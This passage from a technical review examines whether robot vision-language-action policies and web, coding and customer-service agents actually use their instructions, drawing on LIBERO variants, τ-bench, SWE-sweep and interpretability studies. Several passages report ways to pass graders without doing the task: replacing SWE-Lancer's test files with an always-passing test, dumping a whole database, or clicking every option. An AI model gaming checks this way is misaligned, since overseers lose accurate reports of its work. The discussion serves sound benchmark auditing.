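Deleting words at random can remove the one noun that identifies the task, so some loss in performance is unavoidable. Keeping only the content words should leave enough information to choose among ten tasks, yet both policies still lost at least 15 points, seemingly because the form of the sentence was unfamiliar.

With gibberish or no instruction, each policy fell back on a default task. OpenVLA-OFT turned on the stove or put the bowl on the stove, regardless of the intended task. Any one task is correct in a tenth of the swaps, which explains nearly all of the remaining "success". This fits the estimate from the blank-instruction scores that both policies still completed some familiar task in almost every episode. A robot that turns on a stove when it receives no instruction is also less safe than one that stops.

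With unreadable instructions, OpenVLA-OFT still did the scene's own task in 97 to 100% of episodes on the Object suite, while π0.5 did so in 62 to 72%. On the Spatial suite, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 61 to 64% of episodes when trained on Spatial alone and in 82 to 86% when trained on all four suites. The version trained on Spatial alone tended to either pass or fail a given task every time.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a similar pattern in X-VLA, a policy with about one billion parameters. Without an instruction, it succeeded 10% of the time on Goal, 48% on Spatial and 60% on Object. Their π0.5 scored 22% on Object, compared with the 56.6% that Fang and colleagues measured with blank instructions. This is another reason not to treat the score a policy gets without an instruction as a measurement of the benchmark.

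### New tasks in familiar scenes

The swaps on Goal only used tasks that the policy had practised in that scene. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark called LIBERO-CF, for "counterfactual", from tasks that the fine-tuning data had rarely or never paired with the scene. It keeps LIBERO's layouts and has 50 tasks in four suites:

- CF-Spatial, with 15 tasks that involve objects previously in the background
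- CF-Object, with 10 tasks that name a different object to pick up
- CF-Long, with 10 longer tasks that involve new targets
- CF-OOD, with 15 tasks that involve objects absent from the fine-tuning data (OOD stands for "out of distribution")

Each policy attempted every task 50 times. Fang and colleagues measured the success rate and the *grounding rate*, the share of episodes in which the gripper touched the object named in the instruction, whether or not the robot finished the task. They also computed both rates for the scene's own task.

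| Policy | Touched the named object | Completed the instructed task | Touched the usual object | Completed the scene's own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

All four policies completed the scene's own task far more often than the instructed one. X-VLA's average is misleading because the policy completed 47.6% of CF-Long episodes but less than 5% in each of the other suites, including none in CF-Object.

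Hou and Zhao designed LangGap to find out which part of an instruction causes the trouble. Its 59 new tasks use the Spatial, Object and Goal scenes, and they checked in the simulator that each was possible. π0.5's score of 21.4% on these tasks, against 93.8% on the 40 original ones, is an average over four kinds of change:

| Change to the instruction | New tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Different object to move | 38 | 29.3% |
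| Different destination | 13 | 0% |
| The other of two identical bowls | 5 | 11.0% |
| Open a drawer instead | 3 | 31.7% |

π0.5 failed all 260 episodes when the instruction named a different destination. Its results with the other changed instructions varied widely by task. Nine of its 11 successes with the second bowl came from one task, and it opened the middle drawer in 13 of 20 attempts but never opened the bottom one. It succeeded in 3 of 160 attempts when asked to move a ramekin or a box of cookies in a Spatial scene.

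π0.5 uses the destination in an instruction where training required it to. It scores 97% on Goal's original tasks, some of which differ only in where the bowl should go. Hou and Zhao's conclusion that the model almost completely ignores descriptions of the destination is therefore too broad. Twelve of the 13 new destination tasks were in Spatial scenes, where π0.5 had been trained only to put the bowl on the plate.

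Fei and colleagues changed the goal in a similar way, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, and the models' success rate fell nearly to zero. They too say that the models ignored language altogether, but the results of the Goal swaps contradict this.

### Why the scores for one policy differ so much

Several teams have asked π0.5 for a different object in LIBERO's Object scenes, and their results range from 6% to 38%.

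Some errors come from the test software. LIBERO-PRO, the modified version of LIBERO by Zhou and colleagues, also includes tasks with a new goal, and its published scores on them are close to zero. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that LIBERO-PRO's released code gives the robot the original instruction but checks whether it has completed the new task, so a robot that followed the instruction perfectly would fail. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the fault. After correcting it, Chen, Hou and colleagues measured a score of 11% for π0.5 on the Object tasks.

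The same fault affects LIBERO-PRO's paraphrases. If Zhou and colleagues used this code for their published scores, they may have found that mild rewording made almost no difference because they tested the original sentence twice.

The table compares the results for π0.5 when the instruction named another object in an Object scene.

| Study | Instructed task | Scene's own task |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 5.8% | 66.8% |
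| Chen, Hou and colleagues | 11.0% | not given |
| *Encoded but Not in Control* | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| Xie and Alanwar | 28% | 30% |
| Hou and Zhao | 37.7% | not given |

The teams used different tasks and, in some cases, different released versions of π0.5. Results may also depend on how many of its predicted movements a VLA carries out before it takes in new camera images. Ide and colleagues found that π0.5's score on the ordinary Object tasks rose from 86% to 98% when they reduced this number from 50 to 10. Nobody has tested how much this setting changes the response to a swapped instruction. π0.5 failed most of the time in every study, but the 28% figure may depend on the tasks, model version and settings.

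### Could the robots simply lack the skill?

A robot could understand a new request and still fail because nobody had demonstrated the movements in that scene.

The robots' behavior is strong evidence against clumsiness as the main explanation. A robot that follows the instruction but cannot grip the tomato sauce should reach for the sauce and fumble. In LIBERO-CF, π0.5 instead skilfully delivered the wrong object, completing the scene's own task in 60.9% of episodes, and OpenVLA-OFT did the same in 78.6%.

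The grounding rate puts a rough limit on how many failures clumsiness could explain. If π0.5 had finished the task every time it touched the named object, its success rate would have risen from 13.2% to 30.8%, and it would still have failed more than two thirds of the time. OpenVLA-OFT would have reached only 4.7%. If anything, these figures are too high, because a gripper can brush against the named object on its way to another one. On CF-Spatial, π0's rates for touching the named object and the usual object add up to 108%, so it must have touched both in some episodes.

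The grounding rate also depends on how well a policy can reach for an object, so Fang and colleagues removed the usual object from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the instructions. Average success over three policies doubled from 20% to 40%, and the grounding rate rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. π0.5's success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The robots could already do many of these tasks, but the usual object had drawn them away. The gain doesn't prove that they were relying more on the instruction, because removing an object also left fewer wrong things to pick up.

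Other tests show that π0.5 can adjust its reach to an object's position even when it picks the wrong object. Chen, Hou and colleagues moved the target object by 10 centimetres without changing the instruction, and the robot followed the object in 25 of 30 episodes. They then put a different object in the target's usual place and shifted that object by 10 centimetres. In all nine trials the robot smoothly tracked the object and picked it up, although the instruction named something else.

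Fang and colleagues found the same thing with a real robot arm. They placed three identical white cups in a row and fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations with the middle cup, plus one each with the left and right cups. When asked for the left or right cup, the robot went for the middle one in 15 of 20 trials and lifted it every time. It went for the correct cup in the other five trials and succeeded in four. Picking up the left cup takes almost the same skill as picking up the middle one.

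In another scene, the robot was trained on 20 demonstrations of putting an apple on a tray and then a banana, but only one of putting just the apple there. The robot could place the apple, but when told to place only the apple, it often went on to add the banana.

The objection is stronger for some other policies. π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of CF-Spatial episodes but completed only 34.4%, so about half of its failures came after it had reached the right object. Ide and colleagues tested for a related weakness by moving the target in Object scenes by 4 to 12 centimetres, keeping only positions where another VLA usually succeeded. With the instruction unchanged, π0.5 still succeeded in 89.5% of episodes, but X-VLA fell to 22.1% and π0 to 12.9%. A policy that struggles when its usual target moves a few centimetres will probably also fail to fetch a different object from elsewhere on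 the table, even if it understands the instruction.

Chen, Hou and colleagues also wrote a simple program that reads the object's name from the instruction, receives the exact positions of everything in the scene, and carries out the task. It succeeded in 90 of 100 episodes of the corrected LIBERO-PRO Object tasks, where π0.5 scored 11%. The program's success shows that the tasks are possible and that the instruction contains what the robot needs, but not that π0.5 has the necessary skill.

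### Ten sentences as ten labels

Policies follow almost every swapped instruction on Goal but fail most new tasks in the same scene. In that scene, Hou and Zhao measured π0.5's success rate at 97% on the ten original tasks and 30% on nine new ones. Both results are possible if the policy has learned each of the ten original sentences as a label for one practised behaviour, which doesn't require learning what "on" means.

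Chen, Hou and colleagues describe an idealised version of such a policy. Given an instruction ℓ, it finds the closest of the training instructions $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_n$ and performs the behaviour that goes with it:

$$k(\ell) = \arg\min_j \; d\big(f(\ell), f(\ell_j)\big)$$

Here f turns a sentence into a list of numbers, d measures the distance between two such lists, and k(ℓ) is the index of the training instruction closest to ℓ. This policy would score 100% on Goal with the original sentences, and it would still work with mild paraphrases because each is closest to the sentence it came from. It would carry out a new task only when a practised behaviour happened to satisfy the request.

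π0.5 was tested on Goal instructions edited to specify a new task, and a person watched each episode and judged what the robot had done.

| Part of the instruction changed | Episodes | Original task | Another practised task | New task | No clear task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Several parts | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
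| Cut to the first step | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 55 | 44 | 15 | 6 |

The robot did one of its practised tasks in 99 of 120 episodes, and the new task, or something close to it, in 15. In one case it put the bowl on the cabinet when the instruction specified the plate. A second person independently labelled 117 of the 381 episodes in the full study, which covered all four suites. The two labellers agreed 91% of the time on whether the robot had fallen back on a practised behaviour.

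The 44 episodes in which the robot did another task it had practised are the most informative, because a robot that ignored the instruction would have had no reason to switch tasks when the words changed. Even the 55 episodes in which it did the original task depended on language, since the Goal scene is the same for all ten tasks and only the unchanged words could have identified the original one. Changing several parts of the sentence made switching to another task much more common, as one would expect if the edits had brought the sentence closer to another task's label.

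Chen, Hou and colleagues also checked whether word matching could predict the switches. In 22 of 45 such episodes, drawn from a slightly different set, a standard measure of shared words identified the task the robot did. Guessing among ten tasks would be right in four or five. Word overlap is therefore part of the explanation, but the policy must also compare sentences in some other way.

Treating instructions as labels would also explain why OpenVLA-OFT did little better than chance on Goal when Dong and colleagues translated the instructions. A French translation keeps an instruction's meaning but isn't close to any label the policy was trained on.

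Some policies can match an instruction to its task only when the wording is nearly exact. Ide and colleagues added two irrelevant words to the end of ordinary instructions, as in "place it in the basket instead presumably". On Goal, this lowered the success rate of SmolVLA, a VLA with 450 million parameters, by 61.6 points, and that of a version fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus by 51.2 points. Both had followed swapped instructions on the same suite. But in a similar test on Object, two extra words lowered the success rates of six other policies by less than five points each.

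π0.5 is more than a lookup table, however. It carried out some new tasks that no label covers, including a third of LangGap's episodes with a different object in the Goal scene. On a real arm, it picked up a Rubik's Cube in 5 of 10 trials and a basketball in 6 of 10, although the fine-tuning data contained neither. Its pretraining probably helped it to connect those names with what it saw. OpenVLA-OFT shows hardly any such ability in LIBERO-CF.

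Labels alone also cannot explain the Object swaps. The robot received a sentence from its training, and a policy that only matched sentences to behaviours would have attempted the behaviour that goes with that sentence. OpenVLA-OFT instead did the task it had been trained to do in that scene. It seems to select among practised behaviours by whatever distinguished them in training, which was the sentence in the Goal scene and the layout in the Object scenes.

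A high score on Goal is therefore good evidence that a policy can choose from a fixed list of requests, but not that it will understand a request outside the list, even one that combines words and objects it already knows. Choosing from a list may still be enough for a machine with ten functions.

### Changing the request partway through

In all of these experiments, the robot received the new instruction before it moved. *Heed* (2026), a paper on making VLAs more obedient, tested changing the instruction during an episode. The policy completed the new task in 96 of 2,160 episodes (4.4%), and in 44 of those it finished the old task first. Most often, it completed only the old task. When the instruction stayed the same throughout, the same policy completed 81 or 82 of 100 Goal episodes.

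The timing of the switch made a large difference. When the instruction changed after a tenth of the task's usual time, the policy completed only the new task in 123 of 360 episodes and only the old one in 57. π0.5 also tended to continue with the old task. With one pair of tasks, it completed only the old task in 8 of 10 episodes and neither task in the other 2.

A likely reason is that once the arm is moving, the image shows which task is under way, and in the demonstrations the arm always finished that task. The policy may also lack training for this case, because no demonstration starts with the arm halfway through a different task. A policy that follows the new instruction in 97% of swaps at the start of an episode may still continue the original task when the user changes the instruction partway through.

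## What audits of web and tool-using agents show

The robots in these tests chose among a handful of tasks at one table, but a website or company database supports far more. A hotel site's front page, for example, doesn't show whether the booking is for a family going to Rome in May or a lone traveller who needs a room in Zurich tonight. Success usually depends on values that only the instruction supplies, such as a name, a date or an amount.

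*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) tests web agents on six mock websites. In a typical task, the agent has to show hotels in Zurich for two guests from 15 to 20 September. It passes only if it selects the correct city, dates and number of guests, and opens the search results.

Suppose the site offers 50 cities, 100 arrival dates, seven lengths of stay and four party sizes, and the principal is equally likely to want any of the 140,000 combinations. The blind ceiling, the best success rate possible without the instruction, is then 0.0007%. Real requests are less evenly spread, but the ceiling remains low. Suppose 10% of travellers want the most popular city, 2% the most popular arrival date, 30% the most common length of stay and 50% a room for two. If these choices are independent, an agent that guesses all four will succeed 0.03% of the time.

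A benchmark has a limited list of tasks, though, and someone who knows the list can guess better. WebPageBench has 45 hotel tasks, but people wrote only eight by hand. The other 37 repeat one of these requests with a changed interface, such as a different calendar. Seven changed interfaces appear with five requests each, and a dark colour scheme appears with two. If the requests all differ, an agent that had memorised the list could pass one task for each of the nine versions of the interface, including the original, or 20% of the tasks. Like the new textures in RoboTwin, the extra interfaces add tasks without making the goal harder to guess.

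The ceiling is much higher on a page with a half-filled form. If the city, dates and guests are already entered and only the search button remains, the ceiling is 100%, because clicking the button is the only sensible action. If a train ticket form still needs a choice between economy and business class, and 70% of requests are for economy, the ceiling is 70%. The WebPageBench task "add any catalog item to the cart" is nearly as easy to guess, because an agent that adds something to the cart whenever it sees a shop will pass.

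Half-filled forms may also reveal the task in Mind2Web, a benchmark that compares an agent's choices with recordings of people using websites. Later steps in a recording start from pages that already show what the person entered, so an agent might guess the next step without being told the task. Robot demonstrations have the same weakness once the arm is moving towards its target.

### An agent that does nothing

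In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten popular benchmarks for agents. One of them, τ-bench, tests agents on customer service for an airline or a shop. A simulated customer makes a request, and the agent looks up and changes records in a database while following the company's rules. A program then checks whether the database is in the correct final state and, for some tasks, whether the agent's replies contain certain text.

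Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that only returned an empty response. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model had scored 35%. The do-nothing agent did so well because some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent checks the ticket and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged, just as it would be if the agent never replied.

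Another agent printed all the data it could access. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail ones, because its output contained the required text for a few more tasks.

The do-nothing agent passes those airline tasks because the correct outcome is an unchanged database. A robot can also pass LIBERO's Object suite without instructions, but it does so because the groceries on the table reveal which item to pick up. The airline's database gives no clue to what the next customer will want, yet those tasks still don't test whether an agent understood the request.

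The formula for the blind ceiling covers this case too. The airline set has 50 tasks, so 38% is 19 tasks. An agent that always leaves the database alone passes those 19, and the ceiling is therefore at least 38%. If the other 31 tasks each require a different final state, the uncertainty about the goal is

$$0.38 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.38} + 0.62 \log_2 50 \approx 4.0 \text{ bits}$$

That is more than the 3.3 bits in LIBERO's Goal suite, where the ceiling is only 10%. A benchmark can leave the goal very uncertain on average and still have one outcome common enough to be worth guessing.

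The remedy also differs, because a stricter grader would help here. It could check that the agent told the customer why the airline had to refuse, though a lax version of this check might still pass an agent that sent every customer the same apology.

Zhu and colleagues found other ways to pass without doing the task. In WebArena, which tests agents on copies of real websites, some questions have no valid answer, and the language model that grades them marked an empty reply correct. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% by replacing the test files with a test that always passes. That agent would not need the instruction either, but this flaw is entirely in the grader's security.

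An agent that does nothing rarely passes a benchmark that asks it to repair software, because the program starts out broken. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) tested its grader on correct repairs and unchanged code for five such tasks. The grader accepted the correct repairs and rejected the unchanged code on all five.

### What the airline scores can still show

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper behind the HAL leaderboard, reports 14 runs on the 50 airline tasks. Nine scored below the 38% that an agent would get by doing nothing. These low scores don't show that the models ignored the customer, because a model that tries to help and makes a forbidden change fails a task it would have passed by doing nothing.

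The best run, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 28 tasks (56%). An agent can pass at most 19 of these by doing nothing, so the model passed between 9 and 28 of the 31 tasks that required it to do something. The overall score is therefore consistent with a success rate anywhere from 29% to 90% on the tasks that test the request.

HAL's operators at Princeton have since switched to a cleaned-up list of 26 airline tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, explain that earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Princeton's leaderboard page for the shorter list, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, attributes the removals to wrong answer keys, answer keys that break the airline's own rules, ambiguous requests, and past dates that make the requested action impossible. None of these reasons concerns whether an agent can pass by doing nothing.

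It is therefore unclear whether the clean-up solved the problem. The 24 dropped tasks could include all 19 of the do-nothing tasks or none of them, so a do-nothing agent could score anywhere from 0% to 73% on the remaining 26. If the errors were unrelated to whether a task required a change, the agent would still pass about ten. Its score might even rise, because some of the dropped tasks wrongly required a change, such as cancelling a flight that the rules said to leave alone. Running a do-nothing agent on the 26 tasks would settle the question, but the leaderboard doesn't include such a run.

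The best published accuracy is 58.8% on Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page and 83.1% on the page for the shorter list. This difference can't show whether the shorter list has a larger share of tasks that an agent can pass by default, because removing wrong answer keys should also raise scores.

Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether agents pass the same tasks on repeated runs and whether they cope with reworded requests. A do-nothing agent would get a perfect score on both measures, because it passes the same tasks every time, however the customer phrases the request. As with the paraphrase tests on robots, stable results alone are not evidence that an agent used the words in the request.

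### Coding agents without a bug report

The do-nothing result shows what an agent can achieve without trying. In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) came close to testing how well a capable coding agent does when it tries but isn't told the task. They collected 4,068 known bugs from 100 software projects and told each agent only to find and fix as many bugs as it could. Hidden tests then checked whether each known bug was gone.

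The agents also received various hints on 20 of the projects, which had 684 bugs. The table shows the share of bugs that two OpenAI models fixed.

| Information about the bugs | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Lines to change | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Lines to change, one bug per run | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| Bug reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |
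| Bug reports and lines, one bug per run | 87.3% | 82.9% |

The reports made a very large difference, which is good evidence that current agents need them on benchmarks such as SWE-bench, where the agent must fix a problem described in a user's report. Confusion over a missing instruction seems to have disrupted π0, but it probably doesn't explain the low scores in SWE-sweep, because the agents there still had a clear general instruction.

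But a good enough programmer could in principle find all the bugs without a single report. Lieret and colleagues kept only bugs that an agent could recognise by reading the project, for example because the code contradicts its documentation. They used three language models to judge this and rejected 40% of the candidates. An agent can also fix many bugs in one run, so it doesn't have to guess which one the principal has in mind. The 4.8% score is low because the bugs are hard to find, and it could rise quickly as agents improve. Sol already fixed 14.9% of the bugs in projects with fewer than 25 bugs, and 55% in its best project.

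The runs with one bug each resemble the half-filled form, because the agent knew where to make a change but not what was wrong. With only the location, Sol fixed 39.2% of the bugs, a little under half of the 87.3% it fixed when it also had the report.

Failing tests might reveal even more, because they often specify exactly what the program should do. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) notes that SWE-bench hides these tests from the agent, while Defects4J, an older collection of bugs, includes them. An agent that could see the tests might not need the issue report. Nobody seems to have measured this by giving agents SWE-bench's failing tests without the issue report.

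### The missing test on web and desktop agents

Direct evidence for web and desktop agents seems to be missing. No published experiment appears to have withheld the task from agents on MiniWoB++ (short exercises on small web pages), WebShop (simulated online shopping), Mind2Web, WebArena or OSWorld (desktop software). A longer study could include such a test, but it is not a standard check.

Existing audits mostly look for other faults. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes audits that inspect the task files, check the grader's decisions, or compare an agent's claims with what it did. None involves running an agent without giving it the task.

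*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined runs that the graders had marked as failures. Five of 23 on WebArena were acceptable, as were eight of 57 on OSWorld, where another two failures came from broken tasks. Auditing failures can show that a benchmark is too harsh, but not whether agents passed without using the instruction.

In Emelyanov and colleagues' benchmark, websites record an event whenever the agent does something meaningful, such as choosing a city or adding an item to the cart. An agent passes if the log contains every required event with the right values. The researchers acknowledge that an agent could in principle produce these events without understanding the task. They consider this unlikely when a task requires specific values, but say they have not run an adversarial audit to confirm it.

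An audit could test whether an agent can exploit their rules. The required events can come in any order, and for most of them a single match anywhere in the log is enough. An agent that clicked through every city and every date would therefore match the right ones. It would still have to guess the number of guests, because only the last choice counts there. In the mock bookshop, an agent that put one copy of each of the 226 items in the cart would have added the book that the principal wanted. The time limit might prevent this, but the trick is the same as printing the whole τ-bench database.

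The agents that Emelyanov and colleagues tested probably didn't succeed by trying every option. The best one, based on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 82% of the tasks and took about eight steps on each, which is far too few for that. Its successes on tasks with specific names and dates are therefore good evidence that it used the instruction.

### Details that an agent should infer

A good assistant still uses the scene to fill in details that the principal left out.

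Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels or Code?*, tested this with VAO-Bench, a set of 1,573 tasks in which an AI system edits a picture of a chart, diagram or web page. In one task, a dashboard shows measurements of 42, 74, 86 and 95, an alert threshold of 80, and a count of two alerts. The instruction is to change the threshold to 90. The measurement of 86 should then lose its warning and the count should fall to one, although neither change is in the instruction.

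The benchmark scores the requested edits, the derived edits that follow from them, and the preservation of everything else. On a subset of 316 tasks, the image generator GPT-Image-2 made 55% of the derived edits, and 87% when the instruction stated them explicitly. With the same change, DeepSeek-Flash, which writes code to redraw the picture, improved from 65% to 89%. Giving it the original code instead raised its score only to 70%, so the main difficulty was working out what else had to change.

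The longer instructions also raised GPT-Image-2's score on requested edits from 73% to 92%, even though the short instructions already asked for those edits. Some of the improvement on derived edits may therefore have come from generally clearer wording.

A low score on derived edits means the system failed to use the scene, which is the opposite of the problem with LIBERO's Object suite. The preservation score has the same weakness as τ-bench, since a system that returned the picture unchanged would get full marks. Only the scores for requested and derived edits can therefore be evidence that a system followed the instruction.

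Researchers can test whether an agent is filling in details or guessing the whole goal by changing the request while keeping the picture the same. An agent can see from the dashboard which measurements exceed a given threshold, but not which threshold the principal wants. If the principal asks for a threshold of 70 instead of 90, the correct number of alerts changes from one to three. An agent that combines the request with the picture will get both counts right, while one that takes its whole goal from the picture will make the same edit both times.

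## Why policies drop the instruction, from their internals and from attempted repairs

The same OpenVLA-OFT network follows swapped instructions in LIBERO's Goal scene and ignores them in the Object scenes, so something about the Object scenes, or about how the policy learned them, leads it to drop the instruction. Researchers have proposed four main causes:

- The scene already predicts the task in training, so the instruction adds nothing. Lian and colleagues derive this explanation from the mutual-information bound.
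- The images outweigh the words. A network processes its input in small pieces called tokens, and Fang and colleagues note that an instruction usually takes up a few dozen of them, while the images take up hundreds or thousands.
- Training relies on whichever input reduces the loss first. Once one input is enough to predict the movements, little error remains from which the network could learn to use the other.
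- Fine-tuning on robot data erodes the language ability that the network gained in pretraining. Xu and colleagues think the small variety of instructions makes this worse, and Hou and Zhao cite an audit which found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in such datasets are unique.

The number of tokens alone cannot make a policy drop the instruction, because it is about the same in the Goal and Object suites. Xie and Alanwar also found vision-language models that favor text over the image. They gave six models a picture of a marker on a ruled line, along with a sentence that stated the marker's position or a range for it. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range, even though a picture normally uses many more tokens than a sentence.

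The other three causes are harder to tell apart. The evidence comes from looking inside trained networks and from attempts to repair them.

### Finding the instruction inside the network

*Encoded but Not in Control* repeated the Object swaps with π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models. The arm went for the scene's usual object in 86% to 98% of episodes and for the object named in the new instruction in at most 13%. On a real arm, GR00T picked up the usual object in 91% of trials and the requested one in 3%.

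Policies may drop the instruction because the network loses the name of the requested object. To check this, the researchers used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activations. For ten Object scenes with six possible targets each, they averaged the activations at the positions of the instruction's words. From these averages, the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly in π0.5 and GR00T, before and after fine-tuning.

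This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The instructions all had the form "pick up the … and place it in the basket", and the probes read the activations at those same words. A probe would have failed only if the network had erased the object's name, such as "milk", from the name's own position. The result rules that out, but it doesn't show that the name reaches the part of the network that generates movements.

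The probes could also identify the scene from the same positions. Each object's name appeared with six of the ten scenes, so the words alone were not enough to identify the scene. The network must have mixed image information into its representation of the words.

A probe can show that a network encodes information, but testing whether the network uses it requires an *intervention*. A researcher could record the activations for "milk", insert them while the instruction asks for ketchup, and watch where the arm goes. The activations steer the arm if it goes to the milk, but not if it still goes to the ketchup, even if a probe can easily read them. Dong and colleagues intervened in this way when they shifted π0.5's internal state on translated instructions, and its success rose. *Encoded but Not in Control* changed the instructions but not the internal activations, and it does not claim to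 have found a causal mechanism.

The paper does include a measurement closer to the movements. A network normally converts its activations into movements only at the end. The researchers applied that last step to the activations of earlier layers and compared the predicted movements under the original and altered instructions for the same images. The predictions changed in all four models. Random sentences changed them most, followed by the name of another object in the scene, then the name of an object that wasn't there.

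The words therefore affect how these networks generate movements. But the comparison measures only the size of the change, and the largest changes came from sentences that asked for nothing the robot could do. Each model's result is also based on a single episode.

The researchers also estimated how much each input contributes to the part of the network that generates movements. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 26% to 28% on LIBERO, about 10% on the real arm and under 2% on RoboTwin. For GR00T, it was between 12% and 23%. The researchers call these contributions weak, but a quarter is a lot when the instruction is only a few dozen tokens among hundreds. A small share can also determine the action, since one word is enough to choose between two cans. The LIBERO figures differ by only about two points, although π0.5 follows nearly every instruction on Goal and few swapped ones on Object.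 If the range covers both suites, the instruction's share cannot explain why π0.5 follows instructions on one and not the other.

Before fine-tuning, π0.5's activations at the instruction's words clustered by the requested object, but afterwards those in the middle layers clustered mainly by scene. To measure this change, the researchers split the activations into 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variation the scene explained beyond what the requested object explained, and the reverse. In every layer they analysed from the second on, all 12 components shifted from the requested object towards the scene.

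Fine-tuning thus made the representation of the words depend more on the scene and less on the words themselves. This could be because each scene in the training data had only one task, because fine-tuning eroded the policy's language ability, or both. Repeating the analysis on a policy fine-tuned with several tasks per scene would help distinguish between these causes.

### Redistributing attention

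Zhang and colleagues, who built ICBench to test policies with impossible instructions, also tried to repair the policies without retraining them. Their method changes *attention*, the mechanism by which each token draws information from the others. Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a lot of attention whatever their content. The method has three steps:

1. It finds the sinks by looking for tokens with extreme values in a few of the network's internal dimensions.
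2. It selects attention heads, the units that each compute their own pattern of attention, if they draw on the images without concentrating on the images' sinks.
3. In those heads, it cuts the attention to sinks in the text by 40% and divides what this frees among the other text tokens, in proportion to the attention they already receive.

Suppose a head gives 85% of its attention to the images, 10% to a sink in the text and 5% to the remaining words. The method leaves the images at 85%, lowers the sink to 6% and raises the remaining words to 9%, so the text as a whole still gets 15%. The equations only move attention within the text, although Zhang and colleagues describe the problem as images crowding out the instruction.

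The table shows how often the policies completed the original Goal task when the instruction asked for something impossible. Lower is better here.

| Policy | Ordinary attention | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 76–90% | 36–46% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90–98% | 58–70% |
| π0.5 | 90–94% | 83–96% |

With normal instructions, no suite's success rate changed by more than four points, so the method did not simply make the policies worse at their tasks. It had little effect on π0.5. The largest effect was on π0, but Zhang and colleagues used a separate method there that contrasts predictions instead of redistributing attention, so that result is not evidence about attention sinks.

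For π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, success fell by 28 to 44 points on Goal but by at most 17 on Spatial and Object. This pattern suggests that the repair strengthens an existing dependence on words, and that training created this dependence mainly on Goal. If the policies had learned to use the instruction on all three suites and merely attended to it too little, the repair should have helped on all three.

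The test also measures only whether the robot fails. On a real arm, the repaired π0 hovered or closed its gripper on nothing when the instruction didn't fit the scene, which is safer than carrying out the wrong task. But Zhang and colleagues did not test swapped instructions, so the results don't show whether the robot would fetch a different object if asked.

### A coloured square that the policy did not learn

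Xie and Alanwar tested the first cause by changing the training data. They fine-tuned the base version of OpenVLA twice on the Goal demonstrations, once with a small coloured square painted in the corner of every image from the main camera and once without squares as a control. Each of the ten tasks had its own colour, so any single frame revealed the task, and the instruction added as little information as it does in the Object suite.

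Predictability alone did not make the policy trained with squares drop the instruction. Xie and Alanwar tested this policy, whose training scenes each contained a square with a colour that indicated the task. When they swapped the instruction but left the square unchanged, the policy carried out the instructed task in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for the control. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy did the task that the square indicated in only 7% to 8% of episodes, no better than guessing. Removing the square, or changing its colour to match the new instruction, made a difference of at most five points. The policy had apparently never learned what the colours meant.

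Predictability alone therefore does not make a policy drop the instruction. Xie and Alanwar think the policy used the instruction because the base model had already learned to connect words with movements, so it could fit the demonstrations without the squares. In the Object suite, the layout has this advantage, because the part of the network that processes images already represents which objects are where. They compare this to the Stroop effect, in which fluent readers, unlike children who cannot read yet, are slow to say that the word "red" is printed in green.

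This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the head start. The square covered under 2% of the image, and training adjusted only a small set of added weights over 15,005 steps. A larger square or longer training might have changed the result. A more direct test would first train a policy on the squares with blank instructions, then restore the instructions. If the head start determines which cue the policy follows, that policy should follow the squares and ignore the instructions.

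### Rewarding the use of the instruction

Lian and colleagues changed the training objective and left the data alone. Their method, LangForce, starts from the idea that a movement should reveal something about the instruction that the images do not:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \,|\, v, \ell)}{p(a \,|\, v)} = \log p(\ell \,|\, v, a) - \log p(\ell \,|\, v)$$

This quantity is the logarithm of the factor by which the instruction changes an action's probability under Bayes' rule. For the correct action, it is log 10 at the table with ten equally likely tasks and zero at the table with one bottle.

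To apply this, LangForce runs each training example through the network in two arrangements. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the order determines what it can use. Lian and colleagues add 64 learned tokens, called *action queries*, and the part of the network that generates movements receives only these. Training then combines three parts:

1. In the first branch, the order is images, queries, instruction. The queries cannot draw on the instruction, so the movements predicted from them reflect only what is usual in the scene. Errors in these predictions adjust the movement generator but not the vision-language model, so that the latter does not learn the shortcut.
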